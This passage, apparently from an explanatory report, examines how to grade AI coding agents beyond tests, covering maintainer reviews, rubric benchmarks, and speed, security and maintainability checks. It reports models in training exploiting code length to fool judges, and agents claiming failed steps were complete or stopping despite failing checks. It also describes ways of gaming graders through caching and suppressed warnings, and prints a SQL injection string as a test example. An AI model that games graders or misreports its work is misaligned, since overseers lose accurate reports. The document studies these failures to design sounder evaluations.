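The AI-written changes were mixed with 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. The researchers used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of the tasks and the maintainers would merge its changes on 24%, its adjusted merge rate is 24% divided by 0.68, or about 35%. The gap between its pass rate and its merge rate then falls from 36 percentage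 points to 25.

The real averages were close to this example. Merge rates were 24.2 points below test scores after the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

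The evidence for a gap is strong, but its size is less certain. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and the study's margins of error don't account for this. Across that range, the adjusted gap in the example above would be between 16 and 30 points.

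The study also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Many rejections were for bugs

The 24 points reflect functional faults as well as poor code quality. The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a change: it had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions; it didn't properly fix the issue; or it broke other code. Many of the rejected changes had faults of the last two kinds, which better tests could have caught.

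The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved the merge rate, but many of its changes were rejected only for their quality, whereas the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

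SWE-ABS provides independent evidence that the tests were part of the problem. Its stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing solutions without any human review, which suggests that a stricter suite would have caught a good part of what the maintainers found. But the study covered different agents, so subtracting its figure from the maintainers' rejections wouldn't show how many were about quality.

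The library needs to respond differently to the two kinds of rejection. If a reviewer notices that a returned book stays on the borrower's account, the suite lacks a test for this and somebody should add one. But another end-to-end test won't help if the reviewer notices that the rule for fines appears in eleven places.

Each agent had one try and got no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model is more than a year old, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

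The changes were also tiny. The human versions averaged about 17 lines.

### Changes of more than 500 lines

METR made an earlier comparison on much larger changes, whose human versions averaged more than 500 lines (*Research Update*, 2025). The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of cases (±19 points). Staff then read a subset of its changes, and none were good enough to merge as they were. The agents' code was often functionally correct but had problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

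The two studies suggest that the gap between tests and reviewers grows with the size of the change, which would make tests less reliable graders of projects that take weeks, but the studies also differ in other ways. In the earlier one, the reviewers were METR staff rather than maintainers, knew they were reading an agent's work, and counted missing tests against it. Its sample is also very small. Even if the staff had read all 18 changes, finding none that were mergeable would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

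*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that AI-written pull requests that GitHub projects didn't merge tended to be larger, touch more files and fail more automatic checks than merged ones. Large changes are usually harder to get right, though, so reviewers may not have objected to the size itself.

A library system of 50,000 lines would be about a hundred times as large as the changes in the earlier comparison. Nobody seems to have published a blind review of agent-built software of that size, and a maintainer might not be able to do one in the usual way, by reading all the code.

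### Turning review comments into tests

Some reviewer requests can be turned into tests once someone has stated them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. A contributor added a feature by changing a format that other programs relied on. A reviewer pointed out that this would break those programs and suggested adding a new parameter instead. Both versions pass a test of the feature, but only the reviewer's version would pass a test that uses the old format.

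The researchers collected review comments like this one from real pull requests and used them to build 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. For each task, an agent planted a bug in a project where a similar requirement made sense, then wrote two sets of tests. The functional tests check that the bug is gone, and the constraint tests check that the fix meets the reviewer's requirement. The researchers confirmed that every task has one natural fix that passes the functional tests but fails the constraint tests, and another fix that passes both. People inspected all the tasks that passed the automatic checks.

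Four models tried every task once with the constraint stated in plain language, and once without it:

| Model | Passed the functional tests (constraint stated) | Of these, broke the constraint | Share broken, stated | Share broken, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 79.2% |
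| All four | 644 | 221 | 34.3% | 49% |

So even when agents knew what the reviewer wanted, about a third of the changes that passed the functional tests broke the constraint. The failures in the last column are harder to blame on the agents, because nobody had told them about the requirement.

Stating the constraint raised GPT-5.5's rate of complete success from 41.3% to 52.8%, but functional success fell slightly for GPT-5.5 and by almost ten points for GPT-5.4-mini. He et al. suggest that the extra requirement makes the job harder and may steer an agent away from a simple fix that works. Each task was attempted only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

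The 34.3% doesn't measure how often reviewers would object to ordinary fixes. The researchers chose tasks in which a plausible fix breaks the rule, which raises the figure. They also discarded comments about names, formatting and documentation, and comments too vague to test, so the benchmark leaves out many complaints that the maintainers in METR's study would have classed as code quality.

This still leaves much of what reviewers care about. Half of the tasks concern errors. For example, a message about an unsupported data type must name the type. The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that reach beyond the reported bug. When a fix also had to cover related cases, GPT-5.5 met the constraint in 63.0% of its functional successes, and GPT-5.4-mini in 46.3%. The library could build such tests from its own reviews. If a reviewer rejects a change because an error message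 doesn't identify the borrower it concerns, the team can make that a rule for all error messages and test for it, so that nobody has to check it by hand again.

### Maintainers who write the grader

FrontierCode, made by the company behind the coding agent Devin, Cognition, includes criteria that no ordinary test can check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work.

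Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that the maintainer writes. The grader checks them in several ways:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names the agent chose. |
| Does everything else still work, in the project's style? | The project's own commands for building and checking the code |
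| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | The grader runs them on the old code, where they must fail. |
| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's opinion |
| Does the code fit the project? | A language model compares the change with the maintainer's written criterion. |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that misses one. A change that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies. This scheme is a version of the two lists suggested earlier for the library's tests.

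One published task shows what the rubric adds. A C++ project needed all its warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will receive only the first line of each. This is the same weakness as in program B, and the maintainer made it a blocker. Another maintainer might have taken off a few points instead, which would have made the model's score on the task very different.

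Each rubric's author has to look for mistakes in it by acting as a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to get a bad solution accepted. The author also writes a valid but unusual solution, to check whether the grader wrongly rejects it, and four more solutions that should get scores spread between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher reviews every task. Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% reduction in misjudged solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure in one place only to wrong solutions that the grader accepts and in another to both kinds of misjudgement. The figure comes from the company's own analysis, and the tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check it. A large reduction is plausible because about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks turned out to be broken.

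### Rising scores and a seller's benchmark

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Scores are only comparable within a version and the same set of tasks:

| Version and tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
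| 1.0, 50 hardest | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| 1.1, 100 hardest | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The Decoder reported the figure for Claude Fable 5, which more than doubled the best score from the launch. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 dates from November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison. Using more computing power didn't always help, since Claude Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at its highest effort setting and scored lower than at the setting below.

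A change that meets all the blockers can still lose points for style, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. The share of changes that meet all the blockers must be at least as high as the score.

Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also has an interest in the results because it sells coding agents and trains its own models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% for SWE-2 on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0, but Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, fell about as far, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so there is no sign that Cognition tuned SWE-2 specially to the old tasks. However, Cognition wrote both versions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses its own implementation of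 the 132 tasks in version 2.0, which provides some check on how Cognition runs the benchmark but none on whether the criteria are fair.

FrontierCode's grading may be unfair because its instructions, which are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, deliberately leave out some requirements. Version 2.0 gives more weight to "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

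This seems to contradict the advice that tests should check only what the instructions require. But the agent also gets the project's written guidelines and can see in the existing code how the maintainers like things done. The paper's alternative solutions also give some protection against rubrics that fit only one person's approach. A new library system starts with no code for the agent to learn from, so the library would have to write down its conventions or accept the agent's.

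### How far to trust the reviewers

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had once merged. That makes it hard to treat reviewers as the true standard, but not all of the possible explanations reflect badly on them. A project's standards can change over the years, and the maintainers were also working without the automatic checks.

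In some cases the new verdict may have been better than the old one. When Cognition and its maintainers prepared version 2.0 of FrontierCode, their final reference solution differed from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. An agent that helped with the audit found a security hole in code that a project had merged.

The maintainers' ratings were much milder than their verdicts. On average they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more, so most of the disagreement was about final corrections. METR repeated its analysis with a more lenient rule, which counted any change rated above 80% as a success. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness over details can't explain the whole gap.

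The study can't show how often two reviewers agree, because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them. Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers err only by rejecting good changes. Suppose half of the changes that pass the tests are good, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They then accept 39% in total, and dividing by 68% gives 57%, which is higher than the true 50%. Reviewers do accept changes with problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it examined, including many that introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker.

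Reviewers also respond to whether a change is labelled as written by a person or an AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers on how willingly they would accept a change from each, given that it had passed all automatic checks. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. Experience with code review made no detectable difference. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists cases in which maintainers closed a pull request on principle, or because it looked AI-generated. Hiding the author, as METR did, removes most of this problem, although an agent's style can still reveal that an AI wrote the change.

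Merge records from GitHub are even harder to interpret. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 326 AI-written fixes that projects had closed without merging. Failed tests were one of the two most common reasons. The other was that a different change had already solved the issue, so a developer who trained a model on such records would sometimes penalize it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code.

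A reviewer's yes or no is therefore a poor way to grade a long project. If a reviewer accepts each good change with a probability of 68%, the chance that 20 good changes are all accepted is about 1 in 2,000. A majority vote of three independent reviewers raises the acceptance rate for a good change only to 76%. Real projects can work despite these rejections because a rejected change is normally revised and reviewed again, so an agent that works for weeks should also get the reviewers' comments and a chance to respond.

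The comments are also easier to check than the verdict. If one reviewer writes that the fine rule appears in eleven places, a second can search the code and confirm it. The second reviewer can't check a comment like "I would have done this differently." The library can ask for a specific reason with every rejection, and count a rejection against the agent only if another reviewer agrees with the reason. It can also mix in a few changes it knows are good and a few with planted faults, to learn how strict each reviewer is before relying on the results.

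## Add checks for maintainability, speed, security and usability

Reviewers' comments are slow to collect, so it makes sense to automate the parts of their work that a program can do. An automated test can time a search, or try to open another borrower's loan history, as often as needed. Maintainability is harder to check, because it only becomes clear how easy the library's program is to change when somebody tries to change it.

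### Speed

A catalogue search that always returns an empty list is very fast, so a speed test means little until the grader has confirmed that the output is right. Multi-step SWE, the benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, combines the two conditions in a simple product. In 18 of its 69 tasks, agents speed up existing software such as the video toolkit FFmpeg, from which Lin's team had removed the hand-optimised code. The score for each step is

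*r* = *c* · *v*

Here *c* is 1 if the output is correct, including the output of functions the agent optimised in earlier steps, and *v* is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Each is 0 otherwise, and an answer scores zero unless both are 1. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation steps, the code produced correct output but was too slow.

The speedup is a geometric mean over several functions. If three functions become 2, 4 and 8 times faster, the result is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4. A function that becomes slower counts as unchanged, so the result is also 4 if two functions become 8 times faster and the third runs at half its old speed. Anyone who depends on the third function should set a separate limit on its running time.

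Caching can also inflate the results of speed tests. When Lin's team attacked an early version of its own grader, a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs made an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

The library has no reference solution to beat, but it can set a time limit. It might require 95 out of 100 searches in a catalogue of 500,000 books to finish within a second on a particular computer. It should also time the same searches with 50,000 books. If ten times as many books make a search a hundred times slower, the program will become too slow as the catalogue grows, even if it meets the limit today.

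### Security

Most functional tests check that permitted actions work, while security tests check that forbidden ones fail. Some of them follow directly from the library's written rules:

```python
# Who may read Anna's loan history?
assert read_loans("anna", login="librarian").status == 200
assert read_loans("anna", login="volunteer").status == 403
assert read_loans("anna", login="ben").status == 403
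```

Five kinds of user and 60 kinds of request make 300 such combinations. A script can test them all in minutes once somebody has filled in the table of who may do what. To fill in the table, the library also has to decide cases such as the volunteers in advance.

Other tests imitate an attacker. Typing `' OR '1'='1` into a search box can make a badly written program return every record in its database, because the program treats the text as part of a command. A safe program searches for a book with that title.

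*BaxBench* (2025) tests both the correctness and the security of backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Even the flagship models among the 11 tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. That result counts broken and insecure backends together, so it doesn't show how often a working backend is open to attack. If 60 out of 100 backends work and 30 of those are also secure, the joint success rate is 30%, but half of the working backends are insecure. A customer who looks only at the functional tests needs to know that second figure. The models are also nearly two years old, and current agents may do much better or just make subtler mistakes.

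Attack tests find only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for. A security specialist should spend at least a few days reviewing any system that stores what people read, however many tests it passes.

### Usability

An agent can test a product without following a fixed script, as an end-to-end test does. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes a judge for web pages that opens the finished page in a live browser and interacts with it as a user would. It scores functionality, layout, visual quality and ease of use. Models in training had learned to exploit the length of their code to get higher scores from judges that never ran it, and the team found that a judge that relies on observed behaviour is harder to fool in this way. SWE-Marathon's browser check of its chat service works on a similar principle.

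The library could give such an agent an errand, such as returning two books and renewing a third for a borrower. The agent would see only the screen, and the grader would record whether it succeeded, how many clicks it needed and where it went wrong. This would quickly reveal problems such as a dead button or a missing link.

However, an agent can miss usability problems that would bother a person, because it can read tiny grey text and isn't annoyed by repeated pop-ups. The Qwen team acknowledges that automated judges have trouble with things people notice at a glance, such as whether an animation feels natural. Watching three librarians use the software for half an hour would probably reveal more about a confusing screen than another hundred agent runs.

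### Rules about the code itself

Static analysis examines code without running it and works well for rules with a yes-or-no answer. For example, the library could require that only one file calculates fines. A short script that rejects any other file that does arithmetic with `days_late` would have caught program B, which had eleven copies of the fine rule. In Multi-step SWE's migration tasks, agents update old applications to work with newer versions of their dependencies. The instructions name the outdated constructs to remove, and standard tools check that they are gone.

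Agents can evade such rules too. In another of the developers' own attacks, a submission left outdated code in place and used a settings file to switch off the warnings about it. The grader now captures the warnings inside the running program, where the settings have no effect.

A more ambitious approach is to measure the quality of the code as a whole. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, define two such measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Structural erosion" captures how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

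weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. A function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16 weighs 160. If the rest of the program consists of ten small functions that weigh 16 each, erosion is 50%.

The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 successive checkpoints. Each checkpoint adds requirements, and the agent extends its own earlier program. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and in one run the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source projects. The trend over time is better evidence than this comparison, because small programs written from scratch differ from established projects.

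These measures are only useful if better scores make later changes easier. Orlanski and colleagues also ran three models with instructions that listed bad habits to avoid:

| Model | Erosion, plain → with instructions | Checkpoints passed, plain → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |

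The code became much tidier by this measure, but the agents didn't pass more checkpoints. The plain figures come from each model's best run, so the drops may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign that lower erosion helped, and a grader that rewarded it could train a model to split functions just to raise its score.

### Ask for the next change

A more direct test of maintainability is to ask for another change and see whether it succeeds. Multi-step SWE, published in November 2026, does this with 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total. Each step starts from the code the agent left behind, and agents get two to four hours per step. About half of the tasks start with an empty or skeleton project, and the rest start with existing software.

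| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make existing code faster | 18 | One group of encryption functions per step |
| Add the features of later releases | 18 | A client for the Tor network, over 12 releases |
| Follow a standard through its versions | 20 | An interpreter for the language Lua, from version 5.1 to 5.5 |
| Move an old application to newer software | 13 | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 |

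In most tasks, the instructions and tests come from the same published material, which limits the mismatches described earlier. For the Lua task, the agent receives the reference manual for each version, and the grader runs that version's official test suite along with other programs. Some steps change earlier requirements, as when Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which alters the results of some calculations. Most graders also retest earlier behaviour that should not have changed.

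Nine models tried each task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, although it passed 56.8% of the individual steps. Thirty-eight tasks, including 16 of the 20 that follow a standard through its versions, were not solved by any model.

Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. When an agent reported success and mentioned no problems, the step had still failed 57% of the time, only slightly below the 65% failure rate for all steps.

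Many of these agents stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task about laying out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In successful attempts at the same steps, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test program or the original application.

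### Why a low solve rate doesn't prove decay

An agent that passes each step 85% of the time, with no decline from step to step, completes ten steps in a row only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197). The 18.5% figure could therefore occur even if agents' code doesn't become harder to extend.

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 don't fit this simple model either. If it had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independent of the others, it would complete a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time. It does much better because its successes cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

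Bad code from a failed step could produce this pattern, but so could a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose agents pass 90% of the steps in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half, and no step affects any other. They will then pass 82% of the steps that follow a success and 18% of those that follow a failure, because most of the failures are in the hard tasks. A comparison in which agents start each step from correct code could separate the two explanations, but Lin's team leaves it to future work.

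*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also makes this comparison, using 98 pieces of work reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored more than 80% when they started each piece from the developers' code, but the best score was 38% when they built on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

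That is a huge difference, but the scoring rule magnifies small amounts of damage. The score combines the share of new tests the agent passes with a penalty for old tests it breaks. An average piece of work has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones (0.3%) scores only 68%. One early mistake can also cause failures in many later pieces of work. The result is good evidence that errors accumulate, but it doesn't show that the code was badly structured.

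*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tests agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.9% of the rounds when it started from a correct version, but scored 44.0% when it had to build on its own code. However, the benchmark stops evaluating an attempt at the first failure and counts all later rounds as zero. Under this rule, an agent that solved each of nine rounds independently 78.9% of the time would score about 37% on one attempt. The benchmark credits the best of four attempts, which would raise that score to as much as 74% if the attempts failed on different rounds. The actual score of 44.0% lies between 37% and 74%, so it is compatible with a lot of decay or none.

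### Bad structure or old errors?

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make each later change twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The task, agent and hidden tests were the same in both runs. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

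Agents completed the new change 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When all tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the difference was 14 points. Pan and colleagues then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier code already failed some of those tests:

| The agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
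|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row is automatic, because an old failure counts against the new change until somebody repairs it. But even when only the new change is counted, agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in these cases. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It lost the line endings when it split the text into lines. When a later request required similar code elsewhere, the agent copied its faulty method and failed again. It succeeded on that request when it started from the developers' code.

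When the earlier code passed its tests, the agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers'. So most of the harm came from unfixed errors rather than from working code that was hard to extend.

This reassuring result may not hold for a large project. The developers' versions of these changes had a median of only 17 lines, and people had still written most of the surrounding code. The agents also made at most two changes before the last one, so a tangled design would have had little time to cause problems.

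*FeatureArc* covers larger changes, with a median of 426 lines of program code per stage. Its ten agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but completed only 28.5% of the whole features. To account for differences in difficulty, the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task. Those that had passed the previous stage satisfied the tests for new behaviour 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. Some of this gap reflects skill, since stronger agents pass more of both stages. But when agents had passed every earlier stage, their success rate at later stages stayed between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend.

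The attempts that got that far probably involved easier tasks and better agents, which could hide some decay. Even so, both studies suggest that early errors do more damage than poor structure, at least over a few changes. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice it. The researchers had withheld the test results, so a customer who reports failures after every stage could probably prevent much of the damage.

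The library can run a small version of this experiment before it accepts a program. It would keep a few realistic change requests secret, such as adding a second branch, a different fine for children, or automatic returns for e-books. After fixing any failures in the finished program, it would give these requests to an agent with no memory of the project, then run the old and new tests.

One attempt at each change would provide little evidence. The library would need about 80 attempts on each program to distinguish one on which 80% of attempts succeed from one on which 60% do. The test also measures how well agents, rather than people, can work with the code. An agent can find eleven copies of a rule about fines in seconds, while a human developer may overlook one. If the library expects people to maintain its program, it should ask a developer to make a change too.

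### An agent that inspects the whole project

Some requirements don't fit any of these checks, or nobody has had time to write tests for them. For projects built from a written specification, the Qwen team uses an agent as the evaluator. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, then writes and runs its own tests. It reports the share of items that pass and, because some items matter more than others, an overall score.

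The team used the evaluator to choose training data. A model had produced 19,050 complete attempts at building projects, and the evaluator, which was the same model, selected those with an overall score of 8 or more. The team then trained a smaller model to imitate different sets of attempts:

| Training data | Attempts | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.6 |
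| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 24.8 |

With equal amounts of data, the evaluator's selection raised the score by 1.9 points, but training on all the attempts raised it more. The 1.9-point gain could be chance, because the score during training on all the attempts went from 23.1 to 21.2 to 24.8 at successive measurements. The filter may be useful when training time is scarce, but these results don't show that an agent can replace a test suite.

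A model judge also makes errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored a separate set of generated projects, where a score of 8 or more was supposed to mean that a project passed overall. Projects with those scores satisfied only about 62% of the original projects' tests on average. As with human reviewers, the library should ask for evidence with every complaint, such as the exact steps that make a loan disappear. It can then turn confirmed faults into permanent tests.

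The checks leave different gaps for people to cover:

| Requirement | Available check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time the program after confirming its output, with varied inputs and several sizes of data | Operations nobody thought to time, and loads heavier than the test |
| Security | Try every kind of user with every kind of request, then try known attacks | New attacks, and mistakes in the rules about who may do what |
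| Usability | Have an agent run errands using only the screen | Confusion, annoyance and other reactions of real users |
| Stated rules about the code | Static analysis | Whether the rules lead to a good design |
| Maintainability | Request secret changes and run all old and new tests | Changes nobody foresaw, decay over years, and how well people can work with the code |
| Everything else in the specification | Have an agent inspect the project and report faults that others can reproduce | Faults the agent overlooks, and wishes the specification leaves out |
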